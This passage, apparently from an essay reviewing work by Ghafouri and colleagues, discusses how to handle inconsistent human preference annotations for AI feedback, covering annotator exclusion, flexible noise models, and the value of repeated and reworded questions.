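For AI feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" button, asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and leaving out greetings and other exchanges about which people have no real preference. These changes are plausible, but the researchers did not test them in their study. Nobody seems to have compared exclusion, weighting and rewriting on the same new human feedback.

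When many people fail the same item, the developer should suspect the item. If one person fails many items that others pass, it makes sense to give that person's answers less weight, and excluding them is justified if they are close to random even on obvious pairs.

### Whether a better noise model is enough

Some AI researchers would object that this sorting is unnecessary, because a flexible enough statistical model could account for any inconsistency in the data by giving each annotator a scale and each question its own adjustment.

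Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. Analysts should drop answers from people with no preference, which contain no information about values, but an answer that depends on the wording is still informative about them if the analyst knows which wording the person saw. A single noise term would treat both kinds of answer alike. They add that the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings, which ordinary noise wouldn't explain.

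The second argument is weak because of how they measured inconsistency there. The first is better, but a flexible model could address part of it. The model could give someone with no preference about a greeting a scale of zero for that item, and it could include a separate term for the effect of wording.

The model can't estimate these terms if the data lack the necessary comparisons. Most preference datasets have one answer per person per pair, in one wording. From those answers alone, an analyst can't tell whether a person would have chosen differently a week later or under another wording. Repeated and reworded questions supply that information, so an analyst who wants to fit a richer noise model has a reason to collect them. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would add about $250.
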